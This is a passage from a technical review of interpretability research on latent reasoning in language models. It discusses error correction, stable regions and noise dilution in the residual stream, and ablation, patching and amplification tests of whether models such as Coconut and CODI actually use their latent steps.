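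There are also simpler explanations. The artificial vectors are states that no text produces, so the difference may come from erratic behaviour around them. Heimersheim and Mendel raise this possibility themselves, writing that the plateau results "really just say 'GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution'". One commenter argued that the results don't require superposition and would follow if features are directions and the model behaves correctly. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction seemed necessary, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires. Hänni and colleagues count the plateaus as "weak evidence" for a correction mechanism, which seems about right.

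A plateau could also form without the model correcting individual features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* mentions the possibility that real activations lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers push disturbed activations back onto it. This would still correct noise, but the model wouldn't need a threshold for every feature.

### Stable regions in larger models

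*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* avoids artificial starting points by moving from one real activation to another. If A and B are the states of two prompts after the first layer, and F is the computation in the rest of the model, the change in the output is

change(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. A model without plateaus would show a roughly steady rise.

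The experiment covered five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, then jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The flat parts are called stable regions. Two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" also gave this pattern when one ended in "very" and the other in "in", since these words lead to quite different continuations.

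Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed an almost straight line, so the architecture alone doesn't create the regions. The sharpening levelled off earlier in training in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma didn't, and the paper doesn't explain why.

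In *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, a workshop version of the same study, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest that the regions may contribute to error correction. Thresholds on individual features would explain the single jump, because halfway between two unrelated states, the features of the first fall below the threshold and those of the second rise above it, all at about the same point. But a sharp jump could also come from a model learning to choose clearly between two continuations, so a larger or better-trained model might switch more abruptly without correcting errors.

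Results for similar prompts are harder to explain with thresholds. When one prompt ended in "mist" and the other in "dust", the output of Qwen2 0.5B changed almost linearly from one to the other. If the model rounded every feature, we would still expect a jump, though a smaller one. The paper interprets this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because these models make finer distinctions.

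A network built from units like ReLU divides space into a huge number of small pieces, called polytopes, and is linear within each one. The stable regions seem to be much larger than polytopes, so they are not just a by-product of this division. On a path that crossed only one stable-region boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2 0.5B switched sign. Many small switches must therefore combine to produce one visible change.

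### Distributed and duplicated encoding

Superposition usually occurs with distributed encoding, in which each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. Duplicated encoding stores the whole feature more than once, as when two attention heads both copy a name. The two kinds of encoding make a model robust to different kinds of damage.

Suppose one model spreads a feature evenly over all 4,096 neurons, with a threshold of 0.5, and another stores it in two neurons, either of which is enough. The comparison below ignores any later rescaling.

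| Damage | Spread over all neurons | Two full copies |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a random 10% of neurons | Reading falls to 0.9, feature survives | 1% chance of losing both copies |
| Zeroing a random 60% of neurons | Reading falls to 0.4, feature is lost | 36% chance of losing both copies |
| Zeroing the two most important neurons | Almost no effect | Feature is lost |
| Overwriting the whole vector | Feature is lost | Feature is lost, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

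Distributed features fade gradually and then fail together, while duplicated features fail one by one. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues describe a similar all-or-nothing limit in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*. Their network, designed around codes found in the mammalian brain, computes reliably with unreliable neurons as long as each neuron's fault rate stays below a sharp threshold.

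Spreading a feature out doesn't by itself protect it from Gaussian noise. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so a feature of a given length picks up the same amount of noise whether it lies along one neuron or is spread across thousands. Protection comes from the threshold or repetition. Averaging S copies with independent noise divides the noise's standard deviation by √S, but the copies take up more of the network's capacity.

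The two kinds of encoding can also be combined. *Circuits in Superposition 2* writes the value of each neuron in a small circuit to S neurons of the large network, all of which also serve other circuits. No two circuit neurons share more than one of these large-network neurons, so one circuit can disturb the reading of another by at most 1/S of its own signal. *Rotations in superposition*, a follow-up with a hand-built network, spreads the signal that marks a circuit as active over six pairs of neurons, the most it could use at the chosen network size without breaking this limit on sharing.

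How widely real models spread their features is uncertain. Hänni and colleagues expect a network that uses superposition heavily to have few features confined to one or a few neurons. But in the true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. That would be very unlikely if every feature were spread evenly over thousands of neurons.

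Noise correction could also make a layer look idle when it isn't. If a researcher deletes one correcting layer in the example, the next one might receive noise of 0.14 instead of 0.1, which still leaves the threshold more than three standard deviations away. The model would work almost as well as before, and the damage would show only after several such layers were deleted. This could partly explain why models keep working after a single layer is deleted, although the deletion experiments weren't designed to test it.

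Correction can't explain every case in which a model withstands noise, because it needs some remaining signal, and the noise in the test by Cui and colleagues left almost none in the latent vector.

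## The view that the residual stream dilutes noise

Noise can also fade without anything in the model correcting it. Later blocks keep adding to the residual stream, so earlier noise becomes a smaller part of it. Most of a random noise vector also lies in directions that a given block doesn't read, and normalisation and attention further limit its effect. On this view, much of the robustness is a side effect of the architecture and of high-dimensional geometry. These effects are real, but each depends on conditions that trained models often don't meet.

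### A growing stream

Suppose noise ε enters at layer l and the later layers merely carry it along. If the stream's norm grows by a factor g per layer, the noise after n more layers has the relative size

‖ε‖ / ‖x(l+n)‖ = (‖ε‖ / ‖x(l)‖) · 1/gⁿ

If the norm of the residual stream grows by 5 per cent per layer, the noise shrinks sevenfold relative to the stream over 40 layers (1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7). Noise with half the stream's norm initially rotates the stream by about 27 degrees, but after 40 layers the rotation is only 4 degrees.

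Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about this size in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. From layer 5 to layer 41 the norm grew by roughly 4.5 per cent per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models they examined also had long phases of exponential growth, although the norm fell in some models from EleutherAI. They tentatively suggest that blocks write new features slightly larger than the old ones, making the old ones relatively smaller, because this is easier than subtracting them. Subtraction would be difficult because each block receives only the normalised stream, which doesn't preserve the old features' original size.

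Growth can be faster than this. *LayerRoPE* says the norm commonly grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over the five layers it examined. At each of those layers, the norm was 5 to 20 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama, so noise with the same standard deviation is a much stronger disturbance in Llama.

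But as the residual stream grows, the original signal shrinks relative to the whole along with the noise. Suppose the stream contains the result of Carmen's crosswords when the noise arrives, and later layers change neither. If the stream grows sevenfold, both become seven times smaller relative to the whole, and the ratio between them stays the same. Engineers treat this shrinkage as a defect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the developers of the Kimi models use "dilution" for the shrinking share of each layer's output, and that their remedy lets a layer select from earlier outputs instead of receiving their plain sum.

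Dilution therefore protects the answer only if the answer depends on content that later layers add, or if those layers reinforce the signal without reinforcing the noise. There is some evidence that layers reinforce what is already in the stream. To increase the stream's norm by 4.5 per cent, a block's output must be 30 per cent as long as the stream if it is at right angles to it (√(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30), but only 4.5 per cent as long if it points the same way. Heimersheim and Turner found that the actual outputs were much too short to produce this growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that in fifteen of sixteen models the states were more similar across layers than uncorrelated updates would make them, which they attribute largely to correlated updates. Neither result shows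 that the reinforced part is the part the answer depends on.

### When later layers amplify the noise

The calculation so far assumes that later blocks ignore the noise. In fact they read it, and their outputs change. If each layer multiplies the disturbance by a factor a, its relative size changes by

a / g

per layer. With g = 1.05 and a = 1.08, the noise triples relative to the stream over 40 layers instead of shrinking sevenfold. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point about any disturbance that a block passes on. Each normalisation weakens it more when the stream is longer, each linear map can strengthen it again, and nothing guarantees that the product stays below 1.

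Measurements show that disturbances can grow or shrink as they pass through the network. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) injected Gaussian noise into Llama 2 7B at different depths. At a relative size of 0.01, noise injected in early layers grew relative to the stream, while noise injected in middle or late layers shrank. At a relative size of 0.0001, the noise grew whichever layer it was injected into.

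Simple dilution can't explain that difference, because the formula reduces large and small noise by the same factor. According to the paper, each layer responds almost linearly to very small noise, and these linear responses amplify it. Rounding could also contribute if the model ran in 16-bit precision, where the relative rounding error can exceed 0.0001. The larger noise is closer to what researchers use to test whether an answer survives, and at that size the outcome depends on where the noise enters.

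### How much of the noise a block reads

Suppose a block reads the stream along one direction w of length 1. The reading picks up w · ε from the noise, and for Gaussian noise its typical size is

|w · ε| ≈ ‖ε‖ / √d

For d = 2,048, the noise's component along a feature's direction is typically about 1/45 of the noise's length. Even if the noise is as long as the stream vector, a feature with a tenth of the stream's length still stands out, because its component is 0.10 of that length and the noise's is about 0.022. This requires no threshold. The same geometry keeps interference between superposed features small.

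The protection weakens as a block reads more directions. A block that reads k orthogonal directions picks up √(k/d) of the noise's length. This is about 18 per cent for an attention head that reads 64 of 2,048 dimensions, and a block that reads the whole space receives all of the noise. Weak features also get no protection. In the example, a feature with less than 1/45 of the stream's length would be smaller than the noise along its direction.

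As with superposed features, the protection disappears if the disturbance lies along a direction that the block reads. Steering experiments usually add this kind of disturbance. Swapping is similar, because the difference between two real latent vectors is not a random direction. The 1/√d effect therefore can't explain why a model keeps its answer after a swap, as Zhang and colleagues' models mostly did.

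Random noise may not stay random either. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated how small disturbances pass through the layers of three large language models, and found that training funnels them into a small fraction of the stream's effective dimensions. This could help, because a random vector has only a small part of its length in those dimensions, but it could also do harm if the part that survives ends up where later blocks read most. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that perturbations of size 0.1 were amplified much more in some directions than in others, while perturbations of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew by similar, very large factors in nearly all directions.

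### Normalisation and clean positions

Normalisation makes a block respond less to a change in its input when the stream is longer, which is why Sun and colleagues expect deep layers to contribute little. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives the bound

‖LN(h) − LN(h′)‖ ≤ (2√d / r) · ‖h − h′‖

for two states h and h′ that stay at least r away from zero. When the stream is seven times longer, the bound for a disturbance of the same size is seven times lower. Normalisation also puts a ceiling on what an attention head can pass on from any position, √d times the norm of its weight matrices, however large the noise there is.

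This explains why the extreme noise in the experiments by Cui and colleagues didn't overwhelm the rest of the model. Other positions read a vector of normal length that points in the wrong direction. Dilution can't recover the signal at the damaged position itself. In Llama 3.2 1B the noise was about 100 times as long as the latent vector, so even if later layers increased the signal sevenfold, its share of the total would be only about 7 per cent. When the model still answered correctly, it probably relied on other positions.

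Attention provides access to those positions. Its output is a weighted average,

output = Σ a(j) · v(j)

where a(j) is the weight on position j, v(j) is the information read there, and the weights add up to 1. If 6 of 106 positions are noisy and attention is spread evenly, the noisy ones supply 6 per cent of the average. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* uses the same idea to argue that a prompt of fixed length loses influence as more text follows it.

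Attention is rarely even in practice. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so if the six noisy positions each score 3 points higher than the others, their combined weight rises from 6 to 55 per cent. Noise can also change the scores themselves. Clean positions help only if they contain the information needed for the answer. In Carmen's puzzle, the question still lists 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each, but the intermediate result of 30 is available only if the model stored it elsewhere or computes it again. Dilution then depends on redundancy and is not a separate explanation.

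### A few very large coordinates

These estimates all use the norm of the whole stream, which can mislead if a few coordinates supply most of it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, summarises earlier findings that some coordinates are thousands of times larger than the median, mostly at the first token. These coordinates stay nearly constant through most of the network and barely depend on the input, but setting just the largest few to zero makes the model collapse.

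A vector with 2,046 coordinates of size 1 and two of size 100 has a norm of about 148. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate has a norm of about 45, so it rotates the whole vector by only about 17 degrees. Among the 2,046 smaller coordinates, the noise is as strong as the signal, and the rotation is about 45 degrees. If those coordinates contain the information about the question, comparing the noise with the overall norm greatly understates the damage. Growth in the two large coordinates would also look like dilution, but it would not improve the signal-to-noise ratio in the other coordinates.

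How much this matters at ordinary positions is unclear. Gahtan and colleagues found a 310-fold spike in the norm at the first position of Llama 3.1 8B and an 11-fold spike in Gemma 3 12B. Heimersheim and Turner left the start token out of their averages for a similar reason, so that token doesn't account for the growth they measured. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found that norms varied little in seven models, but that the norm was not spread evenly over the coordinates.

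### What noise stability theory proves

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, a paper at the ICLR conference, analyse what attention and MLP layers do to noise in every input at once. X is a normally distributed input, and

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

is a noisy version of it, where Z is independent noise. At ρ = 1 there is no noise, and at ρ = 0 nothing of X remains. The stability of a function f is the average of f(X) · f(Y).

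For ReLU, the function in their MLP layers, they prove that

stability = (1/2π) · (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))

This is 0.5 without noise and 0.455 at ρ = 0.9. Dividing the second by the first gives a cosine of 0.91 between the clean and noisy outputs, slightly more than the 0.9 between the inputs, so ReLU doesn't make this noise worse. But the outputs for two unrelated inputs also have a cosine of 0.32, because ReLU outputs are never negative and have a positive average. Some of the apparent robustness is a loss of contrast between inputs, which would blur real differences as well as noise.

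Their results for attention depend on the weights. If each position attends mainly to itself, the stability is proportional to ρ, and the layer passes the noise on without making it stronger relative to the signal. With random weights and many dimensions, each position attends to just one other token, and noise can change which one. The stability is then proportional to ρ · s(ρ), where s(ρ) is the probability that the choice stays the same. With only two tokens to choose from and ρ = 0.9, this probability is about 0.80, so the product is about 0.72. With more tokens, the choice would be more likely to change. Attention can therefore make the effect of noise worse, even though it gives access to clean positions.

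For many ReLU layers in a row, they repeatedly apply a linear approximation of the formula and find that stability settles at 2/(3π) ≈ 0.21. They call this weak dampening. The value is a poor measure of how much noise remains, because the stability of two identical inputs would drop to 0.5 after one layer and then settle at the same 0.21. The calculation does not separate the growth of noise from the shrinking of the outputs. Similarly, stability falls to zero in their simulations of deep transformers with small attention weights, which they attribute to outputs that shrink from layer to layer.

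The theory leaves out residual connections and normalisation, so it doesn't test whether growth in the residual stream's norm dilutes noise. With noise at every position, there is also no clean position to attend to. The theory describes what the blocks do to noise before their output is added to the residual stream.

The experiments are more informative about where robustness comes from. Haris and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that depends on only a few input bits. The models were very stable before training, and as they learned, their stability fell toward that of the correct function. A four-layer language model also became less stable during training unless an extra loss term rewarded stability. This fits the idea that the architecture provides some robustness before training and that training removes part of it. But the models were tiny, and the noise changed input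 tokens instead of internal states.

They also measured how much each of 256 tokens influenced the output in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma 2B. Only five to ten tokens had a large influence, and the first and last had the most. Noise at a randomly chosen position would therefore usually do little harm, regardless of what happens to it in later layers.

### What passive dilution predicts

If the residual stream only dilutes noise, doubling a small disturbance should double its effect on later activations, without a flat region followed by a jump. *Chaos in reason* found almost exactly this for small disturbances, with an effect proportional to their size raised to the power 0.993. Other measures can show a flat region or a jump even if nothing corrects the noise. KL divergence starts out flat because it grows with the square of the change when disturbances are small. The final answer can flip abruptly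 because it changes only once the noise exceeds the margin between the top two words.

On this view, an artificial vector should be as robust to noise as a real activation of the same length, because the formulas contain only lengths, dimensions and growth rates. One reason to doubt this is that Heimersheim and Turner found that random inputs activated about four times as many MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL as real ones did.

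Passive dilution should also make noise fade at the same rate in every direction, although noise along a feature direction may change the output more because later blocks read that direction. Noise of a given relative size should do more harm when it enters late, because fewer layers remain to dilute it.

Finally, under this view, the noise should keep its absolute size. As the stream grows, the disturbed state should point closer to the direction of the clean one, while the component along the injected vector stays constant. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected vectors into a model and found that the directions converged but this component decayed exponentially. In a residual stream, the component can shrink only if later blocks write something that opposes it. Csordás and colleagues found that early layers in Llama 3.1 70B routinely erase part of the stream. A layer that erases part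 of whatever it receives would also remove some of the noise, even if it doesn't respond to noise specifically.

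## Does survival after removal show that a step did nothing?

If a model answers correctly without its latent steps, those steps weren't necessary for that answer. They may still have contributed when present, because the model may have switched to another route after their removal, as in the two-path example. To distinguish disuse from redundancy, researchers also restore, amplify and replace latent states. The results favour disuse for Coconut on ProsQA, but on arithmetic they show dependence, perhaps with some redundancy.

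### Removal with matched controls

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares Coconut and CODI with two controls, all built on the smallest GPT-2 and trained separately for ProsQA and GSM8K. The pause model goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but it receives fixed, learned tokens at the latent positions, so no vector is fed back. The mixed-stage model feeds vectors back, but each training example has a 30 per cent chance of coming from another stage. The table shows accuracy with the latent steps and after their removal.

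| Model | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8% | 35.7 → 7.7% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 → 91.8% | 30.8 → 39.1% |
| Pause model | 95.4 → 95.6% | 26.4 → 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0% | 41.8 → 25.6% |

Removing Coconut's latent steps lowers its accuracy on ProsQA by the equivalent of one question in 500. On GSM8K, its accuracy falls by 28 points to 7.7 per cent, a loss of more than three quarters. That drop probably overstates what the latent steps contribute, because a GPT-2 trained without reasoning steps scores 16.5 per cent. Part of the loss must therefore come from a format that the final stage of training didn't prepare Coconut for.

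Removing the latent steps raises the mixed-stage model's accuracy on GSM8K to 39.1 per cent, close to the 41.9 per cent of a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning. This is probably because its training kept returning to the early stages, in which the model writes its reasoning in words, and without latent steps it can do so again. If so, the removal replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning, and we can infer little from the result about what the latent steps were doing before. A mixed-stage model based on Llama 3.2 1B drops slightly instead, from 51.7 to 49.4 per cent.

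The controls also weaken an older argument that latent steps must do something because researchers can read a search in them. After each latent step on ProsQA, Coconut gives more probability to categories that lead to the right answer. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which follows many branches at once. The pause model shows the same pattern without feeding any vector back. On GSM8K, the pause model's latent positions also decode to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's do.

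### Restoring latent states

To test whether latent steps affect the answer while they are present, the researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching in which the corrupted run uses a partner question with a different answer. For each run they compare the predicted words with those of the clean run, skipping fixed phrases such as "The answer is:". They then calculate

recovery = 1 − KL(clean‖patched) / KL(clean‖corrupted)

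If the partner question produces a divergence of 2.0 and copying a state reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 1 means that copying the state fully restored the clean output, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that it increased the divergence.

On ProsQA, copying the states at the question's positions restored much of the clean output, but copying the latent steps restored none of it, even with all of them copied together. This is evidence against a strong backup in the latent steps, because a full second copy of the answer there should have moved the output at least partly towards that answer.

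The copying experiment doesn't rule out a weak backup. The copied steps compete with a question that points to another answer and may not include "lempus" as an option. The researchers also copy states one layer at a time, so later layers at the latent positions can still read the wrong question. When they copied only the outputs of the attention blocks, the latent positions did have a small effect.

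On GSM8K, copying all latent steps together gave the best recovery of any position in Coconut, the mixed-stage model and CODI, but copying a single step recovered little. In CODI, copying the question's positions also recovered a great deal. The question and the latent steps may be redundant sources of the answer, or restoring the question may let the model recompute its latent steps, in which case the answer still depends on those steps.

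With Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, removing Coconut's latent steps lowers GSM8K accuracy from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent. Yet restoring all of them in a corrupted run has a negligible effect according to the paper's text, though a figure caption describes a stronger one. A model that needs the latent positions but not their content would behave this way, as RoT did when its slots held vectors from another problem.

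### Amplifying the sensitive directions

The researchers also ask whether an unnecessary latent step could influence the answer at all. For each latent step t, they compute how the loss on the correct answer changes with the latent vector h, which gives one gradient per question. They stack these gradients into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of their total squared size. If the columns of B are these directions, the part of h that lies along them is BBᵀh, and the intervention rescales this part by a factor α:

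h′ = h + (α − 1) · BBᵀh

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes the sensitive part. The largest value tested is α = 100. The control applies the same procedure to an equal number of random directions.

On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part did no harm, but strongly amplifying it flipped answers in Coconut and the pause model significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. On GSM8K, deleting the sensitive part lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting a random part had no effect. Strongly amplifying the sensitive part on GSM8K flipped answers about as often as amplifying a random part.

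The random control uses the same number of directions but does not match the size of the disturbance, which is (α − 1) times the length of the vector's component along the chosen directions. The paper reports the share of the vector's length that lies along the sensitive directions. For k random directions out of d, the share is about √(k/d). Multiplying each share by 99 gives the disturbance at α = 100 as a multiple of the vector's length.

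| GPT-2 model | Directions | Share, sensitive | Share, random | Disturbance, sensitive | Disturbance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 12 | 0.026 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Pause model, ProsQA | 16 | 0.353 | 0.15 | 35 | 14 |
| Coconut, GSM8K | 127 | 0.369 | 0.41 | 37 | 40 |
| CODI, GSM8K | 36 | 0.306 | 0.22 | 30 | 21 |

For Coconut on ProsQA, disturbing the sensitive directions did more damage than disturbing random ones, even though the disturbance was about a fifth as large, so the direction clearly matters. For the pause model, the disturbance along the sensitive directions was more than twice as large as the random one, so size could explain some of the difference. The deletion result for Coconut on GSM8K is the most convincing because both deletions removed a similar share of the vector, but only one lowered accuracy.

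Amplification can flip an answer that deletion leaves alone if the latent contribution is real but tiny. Suppose the question gives "lempus" a margin of 5 over "scrompus", and the latent step changes this by −0.1:

margin = 5 − 0.1 · α

The margin is 4.9 normally and 5 after deletion, so the answer stays the same. At α = 100 the margin is −5, and the answer flips. If the latent step had added 0.1 instead, amplifying it would only have increased the right answer's margin. In a linear model, then, the flips come from questions on which the latent step slightly reduced the margin.

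### Capacity to influence and normal use

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* concludes that the use of latent steps is graded, and that asking whether a model uses or bypasses them is too crude. However, amplifying a latent step by a factor of 100 shows what it could do, and the dispute is about what it does at α = 1. A sensitive direction is almost guaranteed to exist, because as long as any attention head reads the latent positions, the loss has a gradient there, and a large enough push along it will probably change the output. In the example, the latent step normally supplies a fiftieth of what the question does. This can fairly be called graded influence, but it gives no reason to think that the model reasons in its latent steps on ProsQA.

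Replacing the vectors with others of ordinary size is a better test of normal use, and the paper's appendix includes such a test. The researchers replaced each latent vector with the average for that step over the training questions, which removes everything specific to the question at hand. This hardly affected Coconut or CODI on ProsQA, but on GSM8K it caused the largest drop of the six replacements they tried. They also added random noise with a length equal to the typical distance between one step's average and the overall average. In GPT-2, this noise was harmless on both tasks.

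The pause model is the exception on ProsQA, and it shows why survival after removal doesn't prove that a step did nothing. Removing its latent positions doesn't reduce its accuracy, but keeping them and removing the question-specific part of their states does. The states therefore influence the answer when they are present. The model may rely on them and have another way to reach the answer when they are missing, which would be redundancy. It is also possible that the states were never useful and that unsuitable ones mislead the model. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

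Larger models show the same gap between what latent steps can do and what they normally do. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They call the early latent steps "causal hubs" because small edits there can change the answer. One edit turns the second latent vector towards a state associated with an answer, and another moves it one gradient step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. Both edits keep the vector's length constant.

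| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent step | 8.7% |
| Turn the second vector towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Move the second vector along the gradient | 24.1% |
| Insert latent steps from another question | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another question | 95.0% |

Editing only the second vector changes about twice as many answers as deleting every latent step. That vector can therefore be a good place to control the model even if the model computes most of its answers elsewhere. The gradient edit also uses the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it computes the vector, so the experiment shows that the vector can carry such information, but not that it normally does.

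The evidence that early steps matter more than late ones is weaker. Chang and colleagues found that fewer answers changed as they kept more of the initial steps, but this would also happen if all steps mattered equally. To show that early steps matter more, they would need to edit late vectors in the same way as early ones, or remove early steps while keeping the later ones. Editing the second vector to improve the models raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, or at most about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319.

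Chang and colleagues inserted latent steps from another question and interpret the result as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because the output shifted towards that question's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases. If this figure counts how often that answer became more likely rather than less, about half would be expected by chance. The insertion changed only 2.5 per cent of answers, a quarter as many as deletion did, so most of the effect of deletion seems to come from losing the positions rather than their content. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that steering and swapping latent steps had far less effect than doing the same to written reasoning.

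### States the model never produces

Most of these interventions put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Coconut's latent vector on ProsQA, for example, turns by about 67 degrees at α = 100. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even gentle methods have this problem. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another. Combining (r, 0) and (0, r) this way produces (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real networks, and each moved the states further from the natural distribution than natural samples lie from one another.

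An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output is exactly the same as before. The danger is that the state may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with a unit that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

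In the example from Grant and colleagues, this unit outputs 0 for all four natural states, two from class A and two from class B. They take the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) and add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The unit outputs 0.5 for the result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and this alone switches the decision to A. The unit never responds to real examples of A, but a researcher who saw the switch would wrongly conclude that the added vector carries the information the network uses to recognise class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state back into the range of natural class A states, the decision no longer switched.

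The flips on ProsQA under strong amplification could have the same cause. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* raises this possibility for the pause version of Llama 3.2 1B, where amplification had no effect until the flip rate jumped at α = 100. Grant and colleagues also discuss earlier work on dormant directions, along which a model's states don't normally vary but which affect the output when an intervention pushes the states along them. A gradient can pick out such a direction because it measures sensitivity regardless of how much the states normally vary.

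An unnatural state can also hide damage by leaving the answer unchanged in the contexts tested. In an extension of the same example, the altered state still gives A in one context but gives C in another, where the unaltered state would have given A. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change. A latent step may seem dispensable on 500 test questions because removing it causes errors only on questions outside the test. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states from their natural range and testing the intervention in many contexts.

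### Content, dependence and reliability

A latent step can contain the reasoning even if the model doesn't depend on that step, and the model can depend on a step that doesn't contain the reasoning. *Formalizing Latent Thoughts* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) separates such properties. Its measure of causality tests whether latent vectors can replace written reasoning. In Carmen's puzzle, the test would replace the written steps for the crosswords and sudokus with the latent vectors, then check how closely the predictions for the remaining text match those after the written steps. For comparison, the paper repeats the test with random vectors and vectors from another question.

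On GSM8K, with models based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CODI and SIM-CoT passed this test and CoLaR failed. Yet in experiments by Cui and colleagues, CoLaR depended most on its latent steps. These results are compatible because causality in Seddik and Fard's sense is a form of sufficiency, while removal tests necessity. CoLaR seems to need its latent vectors even though they are a poor substitute for the written steps. SIM-CoT barely needs its latent vectors on ProsQA, even though the same kind of vectors can replace written reasoning on GSM8K.

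Seddik and Fard also measure stability, by which they mean that a latent vector reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer, not that it is robust to noise. They sample eight outputs for each question and test whether a linear probe can predict from the vector if the outputs differ in meaning. CoLaR passes this test but fails on causality, and the paper proves that none of its four properties follows from the other three. So a vector that reflects uncertainty doesn't necessarily help produce the answer.

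Noise experiments add another reason why answers survive, which is that some questions are easy. Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, take five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that have no training in latent reasoning, feed their hidden vectors back as in Coconut, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

s(t) = s₀ · e^(−λt) · ‖h(t)‖ / μ(t)

where h(t) is the hidden vector at step t and μ(t) is a running average of its length. The noise is strongest at the start and fades at a rate set by λ. They create five noisy runs per question, accept the majority answer, and let the model abstain if the runs disagree too much. When all five agreed, the error rate fell from 40–70 per cent to below 15 per cent, and accuracy on mathematical problems could exceed 95 per cent.

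Whether an answer survives noise depends partly on how firmly the model settles on it. If 80 per cent of answers survive, the latent steps may matter a little on every question, or they may be decisive on the hardest fifth and irrelevant on the rest. Measuring how often answers change at each level of the model's original confidence would help to distinguish these cases. Noise in the latent states may not cause all the disagreement between runs, since runs that sample their words at random would sometimes disagree without it.

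### Cutting both routes

To distinguish disuse from redundancy, an experiment has to disable the latent steps and the direct route from the question, separately and then together. When the model starts to answer, it can read the states stored at both the question's positions and the latent positions. A researcher could save both sets of states at every layer and replace either set while holding the other fixed, so that the latent positions can't recompute their content.

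The replacement states should come from ordinary text that leaves the answer unknown, rather than from text that gives a wrong answer. If they came from a question with 4 crosswords, a model with two working routes would get 80 from one and 70 from the other. States from a version in which Carmen solves "several" crosswords avoid this conflict because they don't supply a total.

Latent states that are natural individually can still form an unnatural combination, as in the circle example. As a control, the researcher could insert latent states from a reworded question with the same numbers. If the answer stays the same, mixing states from two questions is not harmful in itself. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete dependence), the explanations predict the following losses in accuracy.

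| Explanation | Latent steps replaced | Question replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the latent steps used | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Wei and colleagues' results for DLR-SFT already come close to such a test. Swapping the model's latent states did not lower its score, and hiding the question removed 52 of its 53 points. Doing both could remove at most 53, so the interaction can't exceed 53 − 0 − 52 = 1 point. This means the model doesn't use its latent states, with the reservation that hiding a question is less natural than replacing it. For Coconut on ProsQA, the causal tracing also suggests disuse, since correct latent steps restored nothing once the question was wrong.

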